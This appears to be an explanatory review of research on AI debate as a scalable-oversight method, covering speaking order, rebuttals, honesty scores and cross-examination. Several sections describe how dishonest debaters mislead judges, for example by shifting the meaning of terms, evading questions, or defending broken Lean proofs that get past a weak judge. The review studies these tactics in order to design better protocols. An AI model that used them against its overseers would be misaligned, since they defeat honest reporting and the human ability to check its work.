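*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that, without any training, the second debater had a significant advantage in sequential debates. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The questions had no right answers, so the team measured who won.

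Part of that advantage may have come from how the debaters got their sides. In each sequential debate, one model chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and models tended to choose the side that this judge would like. The real judge had no such opinions and was told to be objective. A model that chose its side and spoke first would therefore often have been arguing against its own view for no benefit, and models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Subjective questions may also leave more room for a persuasive last word than questions with a checkable answer.

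In group discussion, the advantage can go to whoever speaks first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped two weaker models with one stronger model. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. When the stronger model spoke after the weaker ones instead of before them, it had much less influence on the result, and the group was less accurate. This pattern held on average across ten combinations of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions.

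This doesn't contradict the findings about debate. Members of a discussion group vote and can change their minds, so an early answer can win them over. In a debate, the opponent has an assigned side and no vote, so an early argument mainly gives it more time to reply. Xu and colleagues also found that the stronger model regained influence when they prompted it to be less agreeable, which fits the idea that it had been giving in to the earlier speakers.

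They contrast their result with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which models read viewpoints that other models had written independently. Only the reading order varied, and later viewpoints had more influence. Speaking early and appearing early on the page can evidently have opposite effects.

### Changing the order

Wells and colleagues suggest making the closing statements simultaneous. Neither side could then tailor its last statement to the other's, and the critic would no longer be the only one with an unanswered turn. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky argues that simultaneous turns remove the advantage in information but may encourage both sides to hold arguments back until the last speech.

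The proposer could use its closing statement to answer the objection in advance, if it could guess what the objection would be. Suppose a correct proposal is open to three false objections that sound equally plausible, and the proposer has room to deal with one of them. The critic picks one at random. A third of the time, the proposer has already answered it and the critic wins with chance 0.3. Otherwise the chance is 0.6. Overall, the critic wins

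⅓ × 0.3 + ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.5.

That's better for the proposer than 0.6, but much worse than the 0.3 it would face if it could read the objection first. The more plausible objections there are, the less a simultaneous closing helps.

A designer can also swap the order in which the judge reads the arguments, to counter a judge's bias towards whatever comes first or last on the page. This works only with simultaneous turns, because a sequential reply makes no sense if it appears before the argument it answers (Carro and colleagues, 2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used simultaneous turns to avoid favouring the second speaker, and swapped the arguments within each round to reduce the effect of their position on the page. The swap turned 100 pairs of claims into 200 debates.

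In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether judging every question in both orders was worth twice the work of judging it once. They generated a new debate for the reversed order instead of rearranging the old one. Mean accuracy didn't change significantly, and the results became only slightly less variable. Judges often preferred one position, more so in debates than in the other formats, but using both orders didn't change their preference on average. The team concluded that choosing the order at random was enough.

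In training, randomizing the order of the arguments stops a debater from consistently benefiting from where its argument appears on the page, although each reward is still noisier than it needs to be. A designer who already samples several verdicts per debate could use each order for half of them without needing more samples. The critic still has a reason to save an objection for its closing argument, because the proposer can't answer that argument wherever it appears on the page.

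American policy debate, a contest between two teams of two students, handles the last word differently. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends it as a model. The affirmative team argues for a proposition and the negative team argues against it, in this order:

| Stage | Order of speeches | Length in high school |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive speeches | Affirmative, negative, affirmative, negative | 8 minutes each |
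| Rebuttals | Negative, affirmative, negative, affirmative | 5 minutes each |

The speaking order reverses between the two stages, so the affirmative team speaks both first and last. The last word partly makes up for its burden of proof. In return, the negative team gives two speeches in a row, with only a short cross-examination between them. The affirmative team then has five minutes in its first rebuttal to answer thirteen minutes of argument. Both teams have the same total speaking time.

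If a proposer takes the affirmative role, policy debate's speech order resembles a longer version of ABA, and nobody can answer the affirmative's last speech, just as nobody could answer the critic's in PCD-4. Policy debate also forbids new arguments in rebuttals and relies on judges who know to ignore them. The team that speaks last can break this rule without the other team being able to reply.

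Two of the former debaters who commented on the proposal doubted that it would transfer well. Elasky thinks that human formats tell researchers more about how debate fails than about how to fix it. David Africa worries that extra roles and rules would make self-play harder to analyse theoretically, and perhaps less useful. The proposal includes no experiments, so the support for this speech order comes from its long use in human debate.

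### How a listener should weigh a reply

Economists studied the order of arguments well before anyone proposed debate for AI. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which rules let a listener learn the most from two informed people who want opposite verdicts. In one of their examples, a listener must choose between two television channels. An expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which channel is better that day. The listener wants to choose the channel that is better on most days but hasn't seen the reports. Two debaters have seen all five, and each wants a different channel to win, regardless of what is in the reports.

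In the model, each of the five reports is equally likely to favour either channel, independently of the others, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely cases. A debater can show only reports that favour its own side, and it can't forge one. The listener has time for two reports in total. The designer picks the format and a "persuasion rule", which fixes the listener's verdict for each possible pair of reports. The designer wants the wrong channel to win in as few cases as possible.

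A single speaker argues for channel A and shows the listener two reports. If the listener accepts any two favourable reports, A wins wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two reports favour it. The listener does better by accepting a pair only if both reports come from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are the Thursday and Friday reports. A speaker with three favourable reports always has such a pair, and A wins wrongly in only four cases. No other rule for a single speaker does better.

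If the two debaters each choose a report simultaneously, even the best rule makes five mistakes across the 32 cases. One such rule gives B the win when its report comes from the day before or after A's, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours. In ten of the cases, each debater has to guess which day the other will choose, and the wrong side wins half the time, which accounts for the five mistakes. A proposer who has to guess the critic's closing objection has a similar problem.

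Sequential debate does best, with three mistakes. The debater for A shows one report, and the debater for B wins only by replying with a report from a particular day:

| A's report | B wins only with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A wins wrongly if it has only Monday and Tuesday, or only Wednesday and Thursday. It loses wrongly if it has only Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The right channel wins in the other 29 cases. Sequential debate therefore has an error rate of about 9%, compared with 12.5% for one speaker and about 16% for simultaneous debate.

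This rule gives reports different weight, even though each carries the same amount of information. Suppose A shows Monday and B replies with Wednesday. Counting only the days shown, the score is one each. But B would have shown Tuesday if Tuesday had favoured it, so the listener can infer that A has Tuesday as well. A then needs only one of the two remaining days, which gives it a 75% chance of being the right choice. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later explanatory article by Glazer and Rubinstein, describes a reply far from the original argument as an admission that the debater had nothing closer.

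The same reasoning implies, oddly, that Monday and Wednesday each fail as a reply to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains at least one such pair of arguments, so a listener who simply ranked the arguments by strength would make more mistakes than necessary.

People seem to share some of this intuition. In a survey of 58 students at Tel Aviv University, about 69% thought Wednesday's report was a better reply than Thursday's to an opponent who had cited Tuesday's, though both would help. The economists regard these small surveys as suggestive and say the subject needs more experiments.

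But the advantage of sequential debate depends heavily on the listener using the right rule. In another equilibrium of the same game, which looks more natural, A cites its first favourable day, B cites its next favourable day after that, and the listener draws conclusions from the days they skipped. This leads to seven mistakes, more than the best simultaneous debate. Simple rules also do badly. In a version of the problem with five cities, the best sequential rule that refers only to "Far East" and other cities leads to seven mistakes, while a rule in the same terms with a single speaker leads to four. An AI judge working from a short prompt may follow something closer to these simple rules than to the optimal one.

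The model also assumes that debaters never lie. This assumption fits the article-based debates of 2024 fairly well, because a tool checked that quotations came from the text. It doesn't fit PCD-4, whose critic could call a correct proof incomplete without giving any evidence.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention one format that never produces a mistake, but they set it aside because it lets a debater do more than show evidence. The first debater names three reports that it claims are in its favour, without showing any of them. The second debater wins only by showing that one of the three isn't, which it can do exactly when the claim is false. The second debater can't abuse having the last word, because the listener can check the one report it has to produce.

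## How many turns a debate needs

Glazer and Rubinstein's mistake-free format can stop after two turns because the listener can check the second debater's evidence at once. Most critiques are harder to check. Suppose a critic claims that a program outputs 6 for some input when the right output is 4. A judge who can work out the right output doesn't need to hear any more, but any other judge must either trust the critic or hear a reply. The reply helps only if it reduces the dispute to something that judge can check.

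In the notation for the 2018 game, a debate with a rebuttal looks like this:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) = 1.

With perfect players and a judge who never errs, a third turn may expand the set of questions a debate can settle and never shrinks it, because the judge could always ignore that turn. Real judges make mistakes, so a rebuttal can also lead them to abandon a correct verdict.

### Early studies with people

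In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument came with one to three quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to consult the story and any other material the team gave them. They were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

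The team suspected that the arguments hadn't helped because neither writer had responded to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired writers to attack the existing arguments, and gave 16 of the best judges from a pilot up to five minutes per judgement. These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. The judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, though, so the result may not carry over to judges who depend on the debaters.

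Later human studies were more favourable to debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that non-experts' accuracy in judging claims about science and technology rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. All of those debates had three rounds, so nobody knows whether one round would have done as well.

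### A tree of possible debates

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment measured how each turn affects proposal accuracy, using best-of-N selection instead of training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, which made a tree of 50,000 complete debates. The judge, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes".

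Selection works backwards from the end of the debate. In the version without rebuttals, the team calculates each solution's expected score if the critic draws *m* critiques and uses the most damaging one. The proposer then draws *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest expected score. Proposal accuracy is the chance that this solution is correct. When there is a rebuttal, the calculation starts with the proposer choosing its best reply to each critique.

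The team doesn't need new samples for each value of *n*. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst score) to *N* (best), the chance that best-of-*n* selects the one with rank *k* is

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws ranks above *k*, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Increasing *n* therefore imitates stronger training of the proposer, and increasing *m* does the same for the critic.

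An invented example with two solutions and three critiques of each shows how a critique can change which solution wins:

| | Score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Right solution | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Adding a critic makes selection favour the right solution instead of the wrong one, which looks better to the judge without a critique. This holds even if the critic picks a critique at random, since the right solution also has the higher average across critiques.

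### What the critique and the rebuttal added

The tasks were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The judge had to assess the programs and proofs by reading them. The results differed by task:

| Task | Proposer selected on the judge's score alone | With a critique | With a rebuttal as well |
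|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Wins more often but is right less often | Counters the overfitting | Accuracy rises further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rises by about 20 percentage points | Accuracy ends somewhat higher | Accuracy rises further |
| Lean proofs | Overfits to the judge | Counters the overfitting | Accuracy falls and the proposer wins more often |

On the coding problems, selecting programs by the judge's score alone favored those that looked right to a weak judge. A critique lowered the scores of many of these programs, as in the invented example.

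The Lean result shows that a rebuttal can undo some of this. If a proposer wins more often but is right less often, it is getting more bad proofs past the judge. Gould and colleagues don't explain why this happened only on Lean. One possible reason is that disputes about Lean proofs often depend on whether a named lemma exists in the library or whether a command finishes a step, and the judge could not look up the lemma or run the command. The rebuttal prompt also forbade the proposer to concede, so it had to defend broken proofs too.

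Debate also produces more text than a proposal alone, which might itself help. To test this, the team gave a proposer with no opponent an extra thinking budget equal to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

The experiment covered only 28 questions, ten of them from LiveCodeBench, and the team chose ones that Sonnet usually got wrong. They found roughly the same pattern with 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time, and with several other debaters and judges. They still warn against broad conclusions, partly because they didn't test how much the results depended on the debaters' prompts.

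### A stronger critic made little difference

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same proposal accuracy as using a single ordinary critique, and selecting among rebuttals added no detectable benefit. Debate training is supposed to improve the critic along with the proposer, so these results seem to be evidence against training the critic, but the evidence is weak. Harder selection leaves fewer critiques to base the estimate on, and the resulting noise could hide a modest benefit. Gould and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

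A follow-up in the comments on their post compares averaging the judge's score over all the additional critiques with keeping the most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot. Keeping the most damaging critique added little beyond that, except on coding problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of more critiques therefore seems to come from averaging out noise in the judge's scores. A designer could also do this without making the debate longer, by asking for several separate critiques of the same solution.

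Selection did help on five of the ten coding questions, where the stronger critics were better at finding an input that made the program fail. One wrong program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with only two arms, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge's score stayed at 0.59. The strongest critique gave 4, which contradicted the formula, and the score fell to 0.

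The true average is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a tip, one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The strongest critique was right that the formula is wrong for this star, but its arithmetic was also wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false calculation. A rebuttal could expose the error, and an honest correction would still show that the program is wrong, since the correct value is 5, not 6. But a proposer arguing to win would show only that the critique's figure of 4 is incorrect and leave the judge to conclude that the program works.

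To save money, the team also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics often listed several flaws, realised that they weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By that point the judge had good reason to distrust them. With private reasoning, a critic could discard its false starts before writing its critique, so a single critique might be more useful than it was here.

### When the judge needs a rebuttal

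The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the best evidence that the value of a rebuttal depends on the judge. It compared protocols A, AB and ABA with the weakened judge, which had fewer than fifty words to reason in.

The weakened judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth longest with ABA, followed by AB and then A. Alice's accuracy on unseen problems followed the same order. With the rebuttal in ABA, training under the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as AB under the standard judge. The correlation between verdicts and truth started lower than it did with AB under the standard judge, but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for keeping accuracy high than the starting level, though a lower level slows learning.

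In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage over AB. The team thinks this is because two turns already kept the judge's performance stable. A judge who can work through the problem can often test Bob's objection without Alice's help, but one limited to fifty words of reasoning has to rely much more on what the debaters write.

But the team weakened this judge by limiting its reasoning, and it may still have known enough to follow a clear explanation. A judge that is weak because it doesn't understand the subject might find the rebuttal as hard to assess as the critique, much as the judge in the Lean experiment apparently did.

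Giving Alice's solution the same reward as her rebuttal also carries a risk. When a persuasive rebuttal saves a wrong solution, training reinforces both. In this experiment, the better verdicts evidently outweighed that effect.

### Taking the rebuttals away

Outside training, rebuttals have usually made little difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with versions in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions in 94 to 99% of cases, and the critic's first message accounted for all of the benefit.

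In the other two pairings, debate didn't help with or without rebuttals, even though the judges were weaker than the debaters. Rebuttals did prompt the judges to check solutions for themselves more often. Among the correct verdicts the team reviewed, one judge had done so in 31% of debates with rebuttals and 16% of those without, and the other in 53% and 25%. But the extra checking didn't make the verdicts more accurate, and both judges had checked more often when there was no critic. The critics in these pairings were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so they could add little in any number of turns.

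Elasky and his co-authors limit their conclusion to debates without training. A rebuttal that rarely changes a verdict could still discourage false objections over many rounds of training, and a comparison of finished transcripts wouldn't show this effect.

Arnesen and colleagues also found no benefit from a second turn in one comparison with trained debaters. They trained a separate model for single-turn debates about short stories, and judges were as accurate with these as with the usual two-turn debates, which gave them more material. The judge couldn't read the story, so a good quotation was probably the most useful thing a debater could provide, and one turn was enough for that.

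### How much honesty earns

A format can produce accurate verdicts without rewarding honesty, for example if the judge believes whatever a usually truthful AI tells it. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) therefore measure the incentive for honesty directly, with a score called the agent score difference.

The experimenter runs the same format twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let *p*ₜ be the judge's belief in the true answer in the first run and *p*ᶠ its belief in the false answer in the second. The score is

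log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ.

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. If the judge believed both with probability 0.8, the score would be zero and the AI would gain nothing from telling the truth.

The team tested sequential and simultaneous debates with two and four turns. They calculated the score from squared errors instead of logarithms, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. On this scale, a debate in which the judge is always certain of the truth scores 2, and one that leaves the judge undecided scores 0.

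| Format | Two turns | Four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential debate | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Simultaneous debate | 1.383 | 1.423 |

Doubling the number of turns slightly lowered the score in sequential debates and slightly raised it in simultaneous ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that neither the number of turns nor their order had a significant effect.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 1.235 without any arguments, which corresponds to an average belief of about 81% in the true answer. The simultaneous debates raised that belief to about 85% with two turns and 86% with four. Since the whole debate added only about five percentage points, the experiment had little chance of detecting what the later turns contributed.

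The questions were 100 primary-school arithmetic word problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that such simple problems hide the value of longer debates, which in theory help only with more complex questions. A word problem has only a few steps, and one exchange is usually enough to find the wrong one. The researchers recommend repeating the test on much harder mathematics problems, such as those in the FrontierMath collection.

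Consultancy scored far lower than debate, between 0.28 and 0.37. In this version of consultancy, the judge could question the consultant, but nobody was there to contradict the consultant. Four turns gave slightly lower scores than two, so a longer conversation didn't help the judge.

### What each turn costs

A longer debate gives the judge more to read and more contradictions to resolve. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which an advocate and a sceptic argue before a judge. When the team added a second round, the judge's agreement with the reference marks fell sharply. The team suspects that the longer debates became wordy and wandered off the point. The system doesn't train its debaters, and marking an essay is less clear-cut than checking a proof, so the result shows only that a second round can hurt. Limiting the length of each turn can reduce the reading, but a second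 turn for the critic still allows tactics such as the back-stab in PCD-4.

Searching the tree of debates quickly becomes expensive as turns are added. Gould and colleagues made about 52,500 model calls per question, 50,000 of them for rebuttals. The debaters cost about $500 per question and the judge about $3. Without rebuttals, the same search would need roughly a twentieth of the calls. Another round of critiques would multiply the total again.

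Kenton and colleagues avoid searching the whole tree by picking one turn of each debate at random, sampling several versions of it, and playing every other turn only once. An extra turn therefore lengthens each debate without multiplying the number of debates, but it also takes training away from the solution, the only part the developer keeps. About half of each batch trains Alice's solution under AB, compared with only about a third under ABA. AB was already slower than A to reach its peak, partly for this reason and partly because the team had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

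A designer can let the judge end the debate instead of fixing the number of turns in advance. That would save turns on easy questions, but the judge would have to recognise when an unanswered objection is worth another reply.

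## Objections, concessions, recursion and cross-examination

Extra turns help a judge only if they bring the debaters closer to something the judge can check. A debater with a weak argument has an incentive to prevent that, and usually can when the debate is in free text. In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving at OpenAI encountered this problem and replaced free text with a fixed set of moves.

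### Why free text failed

People played all the roles in these debates. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little mathematics but use concepts that confuse most judges. In an early debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant and asking a question of their own. The judge then had two unanswered questions to keep track of. Barnes and colleagues report that both sides often just repeated their most compelling point in slightly different words.

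In the theory, a liar loses because the opponent can pick out the false step and make the whole debate depend on it. But in a free-text debate, the liar can refuse to discuss that step.

The team also noticed that a debater could gain an advantage by setting the framework for the problem. A dishonest debater would break the problem down in a misleading way and then make claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framework than when they presented a case of their own. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was concerned about imbalances between attack and defence, which are familiar from policy debate. The team worried about speaking order as well, so they wanted a symmetrical format in which both debaters

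- move simultaneously,
- make a constructive argument, and
- attack the other's argument.

A two-turn debate between a proposer and a critic has none of these features.

### The rules of a round

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, which must fit within 250 characters together with the claim or objection they support.
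2. Both read the other's argument and write objections at the same time. They can object to particular claims or to the way the argument fits together. They can make any number of objections, but only 250 characters' worth in total.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. If it concedes, the objection becomes part of the argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. This step is called recursion.
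5. The debate ends when nobody is challenging an objection or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, the depth limit. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The team calls this arbitration.

The judge concentrates on the last round and reads earlier ones only to understand what its claims mean. To save space, debaters can number a passage and refer to it by number. The judge can trust that the reference is accurate.

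The outcome of the whole debate may depend on a challenged objection, so a debater who challenges a sound objection can lose even if the rest of its argument is correct. An honest debater should therefore concede small mistakes.

The rules don't specify who chooses the objection for the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test as hard as possible for the honest one. That works in an experiment but not in training, where nobody knows which debater is dishonest.

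### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The dishonest debater says nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
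| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

There are four primes from 11 to 20, so the dishonest debater must claim there are five up to 10 to reach a total of nine. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. Conceding this would lower the total to eight, so the dishonest debater challenges the objection, and it becomes the subject of round 2.

The dishonest debater now has to defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10. It can say that there are three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, those two are 5 and 7, so the argument counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in that range is 7.

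Before objecting, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" in mathematical symbols. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore objects that there is only one prime in that range, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two counts don't add up to five.

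### What a concession tells the judge

If a debate ends with every objection conceded, the judge is supposed to assume that it would probably have accepted each objection after a full debate. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong, because debaters can concede for other reasons.

Suppose Alice, who is honest, has a 90% chance of winning. Bob raises a false objection that would win 15% of the time if the debate were decided on it alone. If Alice challenges it, her chance falls to 85%. If she concedes, the false objection becomes part of her argument, but suppose the judge would still prefer her side 88% of the time. She then does better by conceding, and the judge treats the objection as probably valid, even though a full debate would have led the judge to reject it 85% of the time.

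Bob gains too, since his chance rises from 10% to 12%. What the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what the judge infers. The team left this problem open.

### One phrase with two meanings

Recursion made another problem worse. A new round leaves behind much of the context that gave a claim its meaning, and a debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an argument of the following form:

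1. *X* is true.
2. If *X* is true, then *Y* is true.
3. Therefore *Y* is true.

Suppose *X* has one meaning that is true but doesn't support *Y*, and another that supports *Y* but is false. The debater says it meant the true version when the opponent attacks step 1, and the version that supports *Y* when the opponent attacks step 2. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

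This happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg sinks lower in the water and its displacement increases", so the tub overflows.

Some invented numbers show what is wrong with this. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so a 90-kilogram iceberg displaces 90 litres. Suppose 70 litres of ice and the 20-litre bubble are below the waterline at first. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are submerged. The ice alone now displaces 90 litres instead of 70, but the ice and air together already displaced 90, so the water in the tub doesn't rise.

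The dishonest debater can say it meant the ice alone when its opponent denies that the displacement increases, and the whole iceberg when its opponent denies that the tub overflows. The honest debater could explain this switch in meaning, but doing so uses up scarce characters and is hard for a judge to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

The judge can't simply punish ambiguity either, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space. Even "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of submerged ice or the larger volume of water that the ice displaces through its weight. The team expected more trouble with concepts harder than volume.

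### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution was cross-examination. Instead of writing an argument, a debater can ask about an earlier statement by its opponent. A copy of the opponent, saved just after it wrote the statement, replies. The question and the reply can each be up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes, so the judge doesn't have to read them all.

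The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose the meaning that will be most useful later. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. What it does next depends on the answer:

| The copy's usual answer | The honest debater's next move |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Argue that the total displacement needn't increase, so the tub needn't overflow |
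| The ice and the air | Argue that the air escapes instead of sinking with the ice, so the claim about the iceberg is false |
| No clear answer | Rephrase the question, then quote the evasive replies |

If the copies contradict one another or the opponent later changes its story, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.

Barnes and colleagues thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency was the most likely way around this rule. A debater might refuse to say whether a claim is true because it is "framed in the wrong way". But the debater would then struggle to use that claim in its own argument, since its opponent could quote the refusal.

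Choosing the worst of ten answers could also hurt honest debaters. If an honest model misstates its meaning 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of making at least one mistake in ten answers. A judge who treats any inconsistency as proof of lying would then often rule against the honest model.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle down. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with one another and its opponent can't predict what they will say, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move. If the players always choose rock, the other team can choose paper. If they choose at random, they often fail to match. The researchers suspected that games like this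 have no equilibrium.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Ordinary debate can't settle questions beyond PSPACE because the judge reads only a short transcript. A computer could work out who wins under perfect play by trying every possible transcript, reusing the same memory for each. With cross-examination, the transcript is still short, but the debater has to be consistent with the answers a copy of the debater would give to every question it might receive, and together those answers can be far too long to write down.

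Suppose a short program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no neighbours match. She can't write out the colouring. Whichever two neighbours Bob asks her about during the debate, she can name two different colours.

Now suppose Bob asks two separate copies of Alice, each about one country. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so their answers have to come from a colouring that Alice settled on in advance. If her claim is false, that colouring gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob asks about that pair, and the judge only has to compare two colours. If the copies give different colours for the same country, Bob can show the judge that contradiction.

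This problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponentially many steps to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and probably much more.

Barnes and colleagues sketch the argument for a computation of 2ⁿ steps, in which the computer's full state at any step is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result and gives vague descriptions of the states at the start, middle and end. The honest debater wants to challenge the half that contains a mistake. But the vague description of the middle may fit one state that makes the first half correct and another that makes the second half correct. The dishonest debater then picks whichever state makes the challenged half correct.

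A copy saved at the start can answer a question about any single bit of any state, without knowing which half its opponent will challenge. If it usually gives the same answer to each question, its answers amount to a full record of the computation. The honest debater can therefore challenge the false half each time, as in the prime-counting debate. After about *n* halvings, the dispute is about a single step, with few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater now changes its claim about one of those bits, the honest debater can quote the copy's earlier answer.

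This argument requires the honest debater to predict the copy's answers and find a mistake in an exponentially long record. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows because they are copies of the same model. But even identical debaters may not know each other's arguments in detail if each spends its effort on its own case.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) explains that such a result means that, for every problem in the class, a judge with modest computing power can follow some strategy that makes a perfectly optimised model give the right answer. The judge need not be able to verify that answer, and it may be impossible to train such a model. A reader objected that no physical machine could play optimally on such problems, so the proofs don't show that any model people could build would be safe. Another replied that knowing what would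 happen under optimal play is still useful, even if real models fall short of it.

The theoretical gain largely disappears once the debaters have realistic limits. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that if the debaters can carry out only a polynomial number of steps, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check using random choices. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE or NEXP.

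### Cross-examining people

Human debaters can't be copied the way a model can, so the team designed two substitutes for copying. In the version with backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer about an earlier statement can return to the round in which the opponent made that statement. The opponent commits to an answer, and the debate continues from there with a chance to make different moves. If a debate finishes without backtracking, both debaters could predict each other's answers, which has much the same effect as committing to them in advance. This version relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep backtracking forever.

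The other version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room, and the other two debate. They also write notes, which the judge doesn't see, explaining what they mean. Suppose Ann thinks Ben has changed the meaning of an earlier statement and challenges his answer to her question. Ben's partner reads the debate and notes up to that statement and answers the same question. Ann's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins the entire debate.

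If Ben has been consistent, the two answers should look alike, and Ann's partner should do no better than chance at guessing which is his. If he has adapted his answer to what happened later, her partner should be able to tell.

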